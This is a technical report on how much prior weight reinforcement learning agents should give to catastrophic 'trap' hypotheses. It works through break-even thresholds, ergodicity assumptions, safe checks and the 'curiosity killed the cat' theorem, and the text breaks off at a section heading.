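# Reckless and Paralyzed Agents: How Much Prior Weight to Give Catastrophic Hypotheses

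## What a catastrophe hypothesis is and why its weight matters

A reinforcement learning agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns what to do by acting and observing what follows. It usually doesn't know at first how its world works, so it starts with a set of hypotheses and a weight on each. These weights are its prior. A catastrophe hypothesis is one in which some available action leads into a trap, a state after which good outcomes are no longer possible. If the prior gives real traps too little weight, the agent is reckless and walks into them. An agent that gives too much weight to traps that don't exist is paralyzed, and avoids safe and valuable actions because of dangers it never tests.

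A robot runs a small factory and finds an unlabeled switch on the wall. If it leaves the switch alone, the factory earns 0.5 a day. On one hypothesis, pressing the switch starts a second production line and raises earnings to 1 a day permanently. On the other, it starts a fire and earnings are zero forever. If the robot's prior puts a weight of 0.01 on the fire, pressing is worth 0.99 a day on average, which is more than 0.5, so the robot presses. If the fire hypothesis is true, the factory never earns anything again. If the prior instead puts a weight of 0.6 on the fire, pressing is worth only 0.4 a day on average, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the switch is in fact harmless, the robot loses half the possible output every day from then on, because a day without pressing looks the same on both hypotheses and gives it no reason to change its mind.

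Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine, one paying out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000. They made 99 percent of the worlds risky and tested the same agent with two different priors. The catastrophe rate was 4 percent when the prior gave the risky world a weight of 0.99, and 65 percent when it gave a weight of 0.01. The loss is far more than the agent could win back, though it is not strictly a trap, since the agent goes on playing.

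### The parts of the problem

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary in a general form. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of these actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given any history and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given any history.

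Rewards far in the future usually count for less. Under the common scheme, the agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is then the expectation of

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent plans and the more value it loses if it falls into a trap.

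*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) precisely defines a trap in terms of regret, the difference between the reward the best policy for an environment would get and the reward the agent gets. A trap is a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. In Kosoy's example, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. Any algorithm that isn't told which environment it is in will have regret that grows at least this fast in one or both of them.

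As the agent acts, it turns its prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability which that environment gave to everything observed so far, and rescales so that the weights sum to 1:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × P(observations and rewards | actions taken).

This formula has two important consequences. First, zero times anything is zero, so an environment outside the support of the prior (the set of hypotheses with more than zero weight) stays at zero weight whatever the agent observes. Second, the formula includes only the actions the agent takes. If two environments differ solely in what the switch does, each day without a press multiplies their weights by the same number, and a weight of 0.6 on the fire is still 0.6 after a thousand such days. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites a related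 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. If the true environment has some weight in the prior, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, but only for the policy it follows. Its beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently can stay wrong forever.

A Bayes-optimal agent updates on what it observes and follows the policy with the highest average value over its prior. This is the usual ideal of rational choice, but it protects against neither failure. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 to two mirrored worlds, much like Kosoy's, in which the first move leads irreversibly to "heaven" or "hell". The Bayes-optimal agent makes the move that is right in the likelier world, which leaves a 0.4 chance of hell according to its prior, and no other policy would do better.

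Such an agent also doesn't keep exploring until it finds the truth. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with a safe action that always pays 0.5 and a second action that pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a prior weight of one half on the date never coming. With γ at 0.9, a single try at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the weight on "never" becomes 102/103. One more try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent is right, given its beliefs, to stop for good. This example involves no catastrophe, and the threat of one would only make the agent stop sooner.

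The last component is the mentor, a trusted human or policy that the agent can ask to choose an action. Kosoy calls the mentor an "advisor".

### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms work, roughly, by trying everything. Many treat an untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. If the action turns out to be bad, the agent gets a low reward and tries something else. This works only if the agent can recover from the action. When the action leads into a trap, the agent finds out it was wrong only through the disaster itself. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees over broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they meet, because they never stop taking occasional random actions.

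Theorists have mostly avoided this difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. One common assumption is ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Another is that the world resets after each episode, as a board game does. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) uses the example of jumping off a cliff to show that neither assumption holds in the real world. It adds that when there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), including when there are only a few hypotheses and all are deterministic.

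Surviving a risky action also provides only limited evidence that the action is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the real world an agent observes whether a catastrophe occurred, but never how probable it was. Suppose that under the dangerous hypothesis, each press of a switch has a 1 percent chance of causing disaster. Fifty presses without disaster have a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, under that hypothesis and 1 under the harmless one, so they lower the odds of danger by only about 40 percent. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, the agent runs about a 40 percent risk of disaster to get that evidence.

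### Three kinds of catastrophe hypothesis

How much the prior weight matters depends on what it would take to check the hypothesis.

Some catastrophe hypotheses can be checked safely. If the switch starts a fire, it presumably does so through a wire, and the robot may be able to open the panel and follow the wire without pressing anything. Such a check requires an action that is safe under both hypotheses and has a different predicted result under each. The exact prior weight then matters rather little, provided it is above zero and the check is easy enough to be worth making, because the evidence soon outweighs it.

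Other catastrophe hypotheses can be checked only by taking the risk. *Curiosity* recounts that one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't find out and might be passing up something enormous. In such cases, whether the agent runs the test depends almost entirely on its prior, because by the time the test gives an answer, it is too late to use it.

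No experience would refute a third group of hypotheses, not even taking the feared action. Suppose the robot's hypothesis is that pressing the switch starts a slow process that will destroy the factory on some unknown later day. If a week passes after the press and nothing happens, the robot can rule out only those seven days. Discounting helps somewhat, because it gives little weight to ruin in the far future, but it helps less if the agent plans for the long term. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a harder case, in which an agent that models itself as part of its world holds a "dogmatic belief" that merely deviating from a certain policy is strong evidence of living in a low-reward universe. Priors that spread weight over every computable environment, like that of the idealized agent AIXI, include many hypotheses of this sort.

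In this report, a catastrophe hypothesis is unfalsifiable if it predicts the same observations as a harmless rival for as long as the agent avoids the feared action. This covers both the child's jump and the slow fire. A single jump would settle the first, whereas no number of presses would settle the second, but an agent that avoids both actions can't distinguish either hypothesis from its harmless rival.

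Some assumptions let an agent check more dangers safely. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that, in each situation, either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it already has, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have brought. But they assume that the reward for committing changes at a limited rate as situations grow less familiar, so experience in familiar situations limits how bad committing can be in slightly less familiar ones. Plaut and colleagues make a similar assumption about advice, that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Both assumptions seem reasonable for much of ordinary life. But they are also claims about the world, and they would fail if a switch that looked like every other switch in the building caused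 a catastrophe.

### The dilemma, and the choices it leaves

Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the two opposing dangers as "Bayesian paranoia" and falling into traps. It also states that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in every possible world if the same action is a trap in some worlds and necessary for the best results in others, and the agent cannot tell these worlds apart by observation beforehand. The guarantees an agent can offer therefore depend on what it knows at the start.

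Liaw and Plaut prove a quantitative version. An agent faces T rounds in which every situation is at distance T from anything familiar. In one world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In the other, it gives 1 − LT, where L is the rate at which rewards can worsen with distance. Each world has probability one half. An agent that never commits loses T/2 on average against the best policy, and an agent that commits even once loses at least (LT − 1)/2. Both losses grow in proportion to T, so caution and boldness both fail. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls it a big open question what an agent should do where there may be traps.

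The designer cannot escape the dilemma between recklessness and paralysis, but can choose where the agent falls between them by deciding which hypotheses to admit and how much weight to give them. On the weights, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the agent should do about as well as possible, judged by the designer's own knowledge of the world rather than by a simple all-purpose prior. This modest suggestion seems right, but that knowledge is hard to get into the agent because much of it is tacit.

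The third component is the rule that turns weighted hypotheses into a decision. The Bayes-optimal agent averages each action's value across its hypotheses, according to their weights. Other rules consider only the worst case over a set of models, or penalize an action because little is known about it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the average but includes hypotheses with a large loss, −L, even though true rewards in its setting lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has much to lose and grows averse to novel schemes that might plausibly end in −L. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent predicts drops below a fixed threshold.

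That threshold is one answer to the fourth question, when to ask for help. Kosoy gives another, which assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent delegates to the mentor whenever a hypothesis it has not ruled out implies that the mentor would never take the action the agent is about to take. Under these conditions the agent avoids traps with high probability and needs the mentor less and less often. But this depends heavily on the mentor and on some way of applying advice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an algorithm that asks for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could avoid it with certainty.

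Finally, the designer has to test the result for both failures, because a test for only one will be misleading. Aryal and colleagues also ran their slot machine with only 1 percent of worlds risky. An agent that planned for the worse of the two kinds of world had no catastrophes, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had them in 1.5 percent of runs. The cautious agent did better on catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian. The two arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals the regret from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

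## Calculating the weight at which an agent stops acting

Suppose that pressing the factory robot's switch raises earnings from 0.5 to 0.9 a day for good if the switch is harmless. If it is a trap, the robot gets −L a day forever, where L stands for how bad the catastrophe is. At L = 0 the factory merely stops earning, while a large L might represent a fire that also burns down the neighborhood. Let p be the weight the robot gives to the trap. Pressing is then worth, on average,

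(1 − p) × 0.9 − p × L

a day. The robot should press if this is more than 0.5, which rearranges to

p < 0.4 / (0.9 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even weight. At L = 0 it is 0.444, so the robot presses even if it thinks there is a 44% chance of a trap. The break-even weight falls to 0.21 at L = 1, to 0.037 at L = 10 and to about 0.004 at L = 100.

In general, let g be what the agent gains by acting if the action is harmless, and ℓ what it loses by acting if the action is a trap, both compared with the known option. The break-even weight is g/(g + ℓ). In the example, g is 0.4 and ℓ is 0.5 + L.

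Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine, where doctors have used it for decades. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extends it to cases where a doctor can order a test first. *The threshold model revisited* discusses a form of the rule in which a doctor who isn't sure whether a patient is ill should treat if the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient, and the harm is what it does to a healthy one. Treatment corresponds to leaving the switch alone, since both are precautions that have a downside when there is no danger.

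### Weight and severity work as a product

Multiplying out the inequality gives p × (0.9 + L) < 0.4. The robot's decision depends only on this product, so with a weight of 0.001 it presses at L = 100 but refuses at L = 1,000. If one engineer sets the prior and another sets the penalty for disaster, neither alone determines how cautious the robot will be.

Limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't remove the problem, because the break-even weight also depends on the gain. If the trap gives a reward of 0 and the new option gives 0.501 instead of 0.9, the robot should refuse at any weight above 0.002.

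Products also add up across hypotheses. If the prior contains forty hypotheses in which the switch causes a catastrophe, each with L = 100 and a weight of one in ten thousand, their products sum to 0.4036 and the robot stays away, even though each hypothesis would seem negligible on its own.

The slot-machine experiment of Aryal and colleagues shows the threshold at work. Their regret figures imply that in a risky world each pull of the better-paying arm costs 9.6 on average compared with the other arm, while in a safe world it gains 0.4. The break-even weight on the risky world is therefore 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 percent. A prior of 0.99 is far above that and a prior of 0.01 is below it. When nearly all worlds were risky, the agent with the lower prior had a median regret of 609.6, against 9.6 for the other. A prior of 0.2 would have been a terrible forecast in this experiment, but it would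 probably have done about as well as 0.99, because it is on the same side of the threshold. (The 4 percent is a one-step figure. It ignores what the agent learns from a pull, so the exact cutoff in the repeated game may differ.)

### Why evidence corrects some errors and not others

Because the weight on an untested danger never changes, a small difference in the prior can have a permanent effect. Suppose two robots face a harmless switch, with L = 0, and can investigate it only by pressing it. One starts with a weight of 0.43 on the trap, presses on the first day and earns 0.9 a day from then on. The other starts at 0.46, never presses and earns 0.5 a day forever, so a difference of 0.03 in the prior leaves it with 0.4 less each day. The extreme case is the dogmatic prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which can keep a Bayesian agent from taking even one exploratory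 action.

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) finds the same pattern in an economic model of a user who must choose between a machine with known costs and a new one that may be prone to failure. While the new machine runs without trouble, the user grows more confident in it and moves further from giving it up. A user whose confidence is already well below the level at which they would give it up gains nothing from a brief trial, because a short run without trouble would not restore enough confidence to continue, and a breakdown would only confirm the fear.

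A tiny weight and a weight of zero can lead to the same action today, but they respond differently to later evidence. Suppose the robot gives the trap a weight of one in a million and then sees two independent warning signs, each 1,000 times likelier if the switch is a trap. The weight rises to about one half, whereas a weight of zero would stay at zero. Cohen and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent's weight on a hypothesis goes to zero only if the hypothesis is false or had no weight to begin with, so a real danger that the prior includes never loses all its weight. A small positive weight therefore seems better than zero in most cases, but how small it must be for the robot to act depends on L. At L = 1,000,000, the break-even weight is 0.0000004, so a weight of one in a million is already enough to stop the robot.

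### Steady hazards and delayed traps

Surviving an action is good evidence only against dangers that would probably have struck by now.

Suppose first that every press carries the same unknown chance of disaster. A Beta distribution is a convenient prior for this chance because its two parameters act like counts of past disasters and safe presses. Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, the predicted risk of the first press is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. Each safe press adds one to the second count, so the predicted risk after n safe presses is 1/(100 + n). After 900 safe presses, it is 0.1 percent.

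To learn this way, the robot has to survive the 900 presses. Under the same prior, its probability of surviving n presses is 99/(99 + n), or about 10 percent for 900. Only someone else can learn from the record of 900 safe trials without having taken the risk. The prior also gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero, so the predicted chance of surviving forever is zero. A designer who thinks the switch may be completely harmless has to add that possibility separately.

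The hypothesis "safe until trial 1,000, then ruin" and the hypothesis that the switch is always safe both give a probability of 1 to a safe result on each of the first 999 trials. The ratio between their weights is therefore the same after 999 safe trials as it was at the start.

Safe trials can even raise the absolute weight on the delayed trap. Suppose the prior gives 0.49 to "always safe", 0.5 to the steady hazard with its Beta(1, 99) prior and 0.01 to ruin on trial 1,000. The predicted risk of the first press is 0.5 percent. After 999 safe trials, the steady hazard's weight falls to about 0.08, and the other two hypotheses share what it loses. The delayed trap's weight rises to 0.018, so the predicted risk of the thousandth press is about 1.8 percent, higher than that of the first.

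It matters a lot whether the prior names a particular date. Cohen and colleagues use a prior for an action that may start yielding reward on an unknown day, and the same prior can describe a switch that may bring ruin on an unknown day. It gives weight to "never" and to every date, with less weight on later dates. After 101 possible dates have passed safely, the total weight on ruin has fallen from 1/2 to 1/103. Experience therefore reduces a general suspicion that something will go wrong someday, but each date still ahead keeps the same weight relative to "never".

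A third kind of danger starts with one action but becomes visible only after a random delay. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, use the Greenland ice sheet as an example: warming may already have triggered a catastrophic melt that nobody can yet observe. They define the "legacy" of the past as the probability that earlier experiments have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't yet occurred. For a single press that had a probability q of triggering it, and a delay with a constant rate λ, their definition gives a legacy after t days of

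q e^(−λt) / (1 − q + q e^(−λt)).

If q is 0.1 and the average delay is 100 days, the legacy is 3.9 percent after 100 quiet days and 0.6 percent after 300. The legacy falls this way only if the agent stops experimenting, because each new experiment adds to it.

Liski and Salanié point out that older models assume away this uncertainty. Some treat the catastrophe as bound to happen, so the planner learns nothing from surviving. Others assume it strikes as soon as the planner crosses a threshold, so a planner who survives knows that everything tried so far is safe. With delays, the right response to a high legacy depends on whether the planner can still reduce the harm. Liski and Salanié compare the situation to skating on thin ice, where a skater may turn back after the first crack and be nearer the shore when the ice breaks. If retreat helps enough, the planner should retreat first and perhaps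 experiment again later. If retreat helps little, a high legacy makes it optimal to experiment more, because the catastrophe has probably already been triggered. For the robot, the weight to compare with the threshold is therefore the weight on a catastrophe the next press would cause, not on one that an earlier press has already set off.

### How the planning horizon changes the threshold

In the switch example, the gain and the loss both last forever, so a longer planning horizon increases both in the same proportion and doesn't change the break-even weight. Learning doesn't help either, because if the switch is harmful, the agent finds out too late to act on it. The horizon matters when the gain and the loss last for different lengths of time.

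The break-even weights below are for L = 100 and assume that one press reveals the truth. The number of days beside each discount factor γ is the effective horizon as Cohen and colleagues define it, set here at the point after which 1 percent of the discounted future remains.

| | γ = 0.9 (44 days) | γ = 0.99 (459 days) | γ = 0.999 (4,603 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent gain, permanent loss | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
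| Permanent gain, loss for one day | 3.8% | 28% | 80% |
| Gain for one day, permanent loss | 0.04% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |

A long future justifies a risky test if the agent can recover from a bad result, because it runs the test once and uses the answer for years. Keller and Rady's formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a user can keep a known machine that costs 1 a year or try a new one that costs 10 each time it breaks down. If the new machine is bad, it breaks down every two years on average, and if it is good, it never does. A user who considers only present costs should try it if the probability that it is bad is below 0.2. For a user who also counts future costs, the cutoff is 0.6 at a discount rate of 10 percent a year and 0.93 at 1 percent. It approaches 1 as the discount rate approaches zero.

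This result depends on the breakdown being a one-time cost. When the loss is permanent and the gain brief, a longer future makes the test less worthwhile. It also does so when the catastrophe is permanent but slow to arrive, because an impatient agent barely counts a delayed loss. Liski and Salanié discount a delayed catastrophe by λ/(λ + r), where r is the discount rate. Dividing the break-even weight by this factor gives the threshold for a delayed trap. With L = 100 and an average delay of 100 days, a robot that discounts by 10 percent a day should press at any weight below 4.4 percent. At 0.1 percent a day, the threshold is about 0.44 percent.

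How often the agent can use what it learns also matters. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) compares two false beliefs. If people believe that lightning strikes criminals, patient young people will commit a few crimes to see what happens, and the belief will collapse. Under the Code of Hammurabi, an accused person had to jump into a river, and the accuser was put to death if the accused survived. This deters false accusations only if people believe that the river tends to spare the innocent. An accuser could test that belief, but can act only after a crime, and crimes are rare when the system works. Accusers would have to wait so long to use the knowledge that even patient ones don't seek it. The belief therefore survives even though testing it would not be fatal in this model, which treats punishment as a loss in a single round.

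The table's figure of 80 percent falls in the same way. If the robot has a use for the switch only about one day in a thousand, the break-even weight at γ = 0.999 is about 0.8 percent.

### What a safe check changes

Suppose the robot can open the panel and inspect the wiring at almost no cost. The inspection catches 99 percent of real traps and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless switches. There are now two thresholds instead of one. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas for a medical test. In the notation used here, with s for the share of traps the check catches and f for its rate of false alarms, they are

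lower threshold = f g / (f g + s ℓ)

upper threshold = (1 − f) g / ((1 − f) g + (1 − s) ℓ).

If the weight is below the lower threshold, the agent should act without checking, because even an alarm would not raise the weight enough to justify stopping. If the weight is above the upper threshold, the agent should refuse without checking, because even an all-clear would leave too much danger. Between the two thresholds, it should check and follow the result.

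For L = 100, these thresholds are 0.04 percent and 26 percent. A robot that gives the trap a weight of 10 percent would never press without the inspection, but a clear result lowers that weight to 0.12 percent, below the break-even weight of 0.4 percent, so the robot can press. Missed traps matter much more here than false alarms. If the inspection caught only 90 percent of traps, the upper threshold would drop from 26 percent to 3.5 percent. De Rooij and colleagues add that a check that is itself costly or harmful may not be worth making even between the two thresholds.

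Sometimes an agent can do the check by taking the first steps of the action. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, describe an agent that has learned to cross a city from recorded trips, few of which used a certain side street. The street may be a shortcut or jammed. A pessimistic agent with a fixed plan keeps to the main road, while the Bayes-optimal agent tries the side street and turns back if it looks bad. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems the best fixed plan does far worse than one that adapts along the way. The break-even formula treats an action as all or nothing, which is right for the switch because the robot can't press it partway, but too cautious wherever an agent can start, look and turn back.

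### Computing the threshold in a given problem

1. Put the known option, the new action if harmless and the new action if it is a trap on one scale, over one planning horizon. If the gain or the loss is temporary, count only the share of the discounted future it covers.
2. Find g and ℓ by comparing with the known option, and compute g/(g + ℓ). If the catastrophe would come after a delay and the agent would enjoy the gain until then, divide by λ/(λ + r).
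3. Add up the weights of all hypotheses on which this action leads into a trap. If the traps differ in severity, add up the products of weight and severity instead.
4. Look for a check that is safe on every hypothesis, including the catastrophic ones. If there is one, compute the two thresholds.
5. Repeat the calculation with the trap weight and L each ten times larger and ten times smaller. If the decision stays the same, better guesses aren't needed.

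Usually only the value of the known option is measured. The value of the new action if it is harmless is an estimate, and the designer partly chooses the horizon. Both L and p are guesses, and L may be harder to estimate because no one who falls into a trap can report how bad it was. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid estimating L by making it a setting of the agent.

Evidence from medicine suggests that errors in setting a threshold can be large even with plenty of data. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies of how probable tuberculosis should be before doctors start treatment. Expected utility calculations put the threshold at around 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. The doctors' estimates of the separate risks were close to those in the literature, and the gap appeared when they combined these estimates into a threshold. They may have combined them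 badly, but they also seem to have minded a death caused by needless treatment more than a death from untreated disease. In one of the studies, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent.

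## Leaving catastrophes out of the prior

The simplest weight to give a catastrophe hypothesis is zero. Designers usually assign it implicitly, by making an assumption about the environment that makes a learning algorithm easier to analyze. Updating on evidence can't raise a weight of zero, so no later warning can correct it.

### Ergodicity

The assumption is usually ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They add that researchers present this as a harmless technical assumption, though it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly can't recover on its own from a crash.

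If the factory robot's fire hypothesis is true, no sequence of actions can restore the factory once it burns. An ergodic environment has no states that the agent can't recover from, so a designer who assumes ergodicity gives the fire hypothesis zero prior weight, perhaps without having considered it.

"Ergodic" has more than one meaning. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study Markov decision processes, environments in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. They call such a process ergodic if every policy eventually reaches every state, and communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" for the weaker, communicating condition, but both conditions rule out traps. In a communicating process, the best achievable long-run average reward is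 the same from every state, so no mistake can lower it.

An environment can be free of traps and still contain irreversible changes. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that an irreversible change does no harm if the states after it are as rewarding as those before it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a condition called recoverability, which is closer to what designers need. It requires that an agent that follows even the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best one can get back most of the value. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have regret that grows in proportion to time, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). If the agent discounts the future, it may accept permanent losses later in exchange for an early reward.

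The assumption can also remain after an attempt to remove it. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents an algorithm for environments in which the agent can never reach some of the listed states. Its example is Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and some patterns of missing bricks can never arise from a full wall. The algorithm can handle such states, but it still excludes traps because it requires that the agent can return to its starting state from anywhere it can go.

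### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Ergodicity matters because it justifies a popular rule for exploring, which is to assume the best about whatever is unknown. Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, counts how often it has tried each action in each state and records what happened. From these records it computes a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability, and the ranges narrow as the counts grow. Among all the environments that fit within the ranges, it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recomputes whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled.

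When the optimistic picture is wrong, the ranges narrow and the agent drops the idea, so each mistake costs only the time it takes to get back to a good state. Jaksch and colleagues measure this time by the diameter D, the average number of steps the fastest policy needs between the two states that are hardest to connect. With S states and A actions, they prove that the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

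34 · D · S · √(A T log(T/δ)).

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero.

The guarantee depends on recovery through the diameter, D. The number of steps the theorem requires to bring average regret below a given level grows at least as fast as D². If rebuilding a burned factory takes 1,000 days instead of 10, the theorem requires at least 10,000 times as many steps. If nobody can rebuild the factory, D is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A better algorithm would not remove the dependence on D, because Jaksch and colleagues prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in some environment with diameter D, once T is large enough.

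An optimistic robot that has never pressed the switch has the widest possible ranges for what the switch does. In the best environment within those ranges, pressing brings the maximum reward from then on, so the robot presses. It presses however bad the fire would be, because it never weighs the loss against the gain. It then treats every other untried switch in the building the same way.

Thompson sampling, another common rule, makes the agent less eager but no safer in the long run. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. Suppose the robot gives the fire a weight of 0.99. On average, it draws the harmless hypothesis and presses in one period out of a hundred. Periods without a press don't change the weight, so the chance that it presses at least once in 500 periods is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰,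 or 99.3 percent.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this kind of exploration in a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometer area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An explorer that simply went where it expected to learn most soon got stuck in a crater. In 15,000 steps, it reduced the entropy of its terrain map, a measure of its uncertainty, by 3,214. Explorers that had to keep a 98, 90 or 70 percent chance of being able to return reduced it by 7,680, 12,660 and 35,975, respectively. The reckless explorer therefore learned the least, but among the cautious ones, those that accepted more risk learned more.

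### The "curiosity killed the cat" theorem

A designer might respond by dropping ergodicity and giving some weight to every computable environment, including those with traps. Cohen and colleagues prove that this doesn't protect the agent if the designer also wants a guarantee that it will eventually act optimally in all of them.

They study a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. Let V*(h) be the value of the best policy from history h onward, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero with probability 1 as the history grows. The weak version applies the same condition to the gap's average over time.

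Both values are calculated from the agent's current state. Once the factory has burned down, neither the best policy nor the robot earns anything, so the gap is zero and the robot counts as optimal. This standard of success doesn't count the catastrophe against the robot, even though the catastrophe is in the prior. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) finds the same flaw in definitions of regret that compare the agent with the best policy along the agent's own path. Under these definitions, an agent that chooses "hell" over "heaven" counts as successful, because nothing it does afterward makes any difference.

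The theorem assumes that in the true environment, no sequence of actions has a value that approaches 1, the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. It allows the agent to get the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the future it cares about. Under this assumption, given a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed course of action for k steps would cause the event with at least some constant probability ε.

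The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything:

1. Suppose the robot has endless opportunities to press the switch but presses it only nine times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth press, after which every reward is 1 forever. The robot's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the tenth press in either.
3. In the second environment, the best policy would press and get a value of 1. The robot's value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption.
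4. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the second environment. But that environment is computable, so the guarantee was supposed to cover it.

The same argument works for any finite number of presses and any computable course of action, so the agent must try each of them infinitely often. If each try causes the event with probability at least ε, the probability that it has not happened after n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. If ε is one in a thousand, this probability is about 0.00005 after 10,000 tries. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

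The title of their paper refers to the case where the event is the agent's destruction. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way of destroying itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means.

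"Incapacitated" seems too strong for some cases. If an engineer bolts a steel cover over the only dangerous switch, destruction becomes inaccessible and the robot still does its job just as well. The theorem also doesn't specify when either outcome will happen, so an agent might work usefully for a long time first. But it covers the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, and Cohen and colleagues don't need the No Heaven assumption for these. They are Thompson sampling; BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold; and Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which is more likely to go on an expedition the more it expects to learn from it.

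A commenter on the online post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objects that real agents know a good deal about their world. Someone who knows that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow can do well without trying everything. The objection seems right about the proof, which relies on strange environments where the tenth press of a switch brings eternal bliss. The theorem doesn't apply if a designer gives up the guarantee for such environments. The post's author replies that an agent with more ordinary uncertainty must still choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. When another commenter suggests a Bayes-optimal agent, the author answers that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior. The theorem is therefore a good reason to stop demanding optimality in every environment, but it doesn't determine how much prior weight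 to give a catastrophic hypothesis.

### Mentee and its experiment

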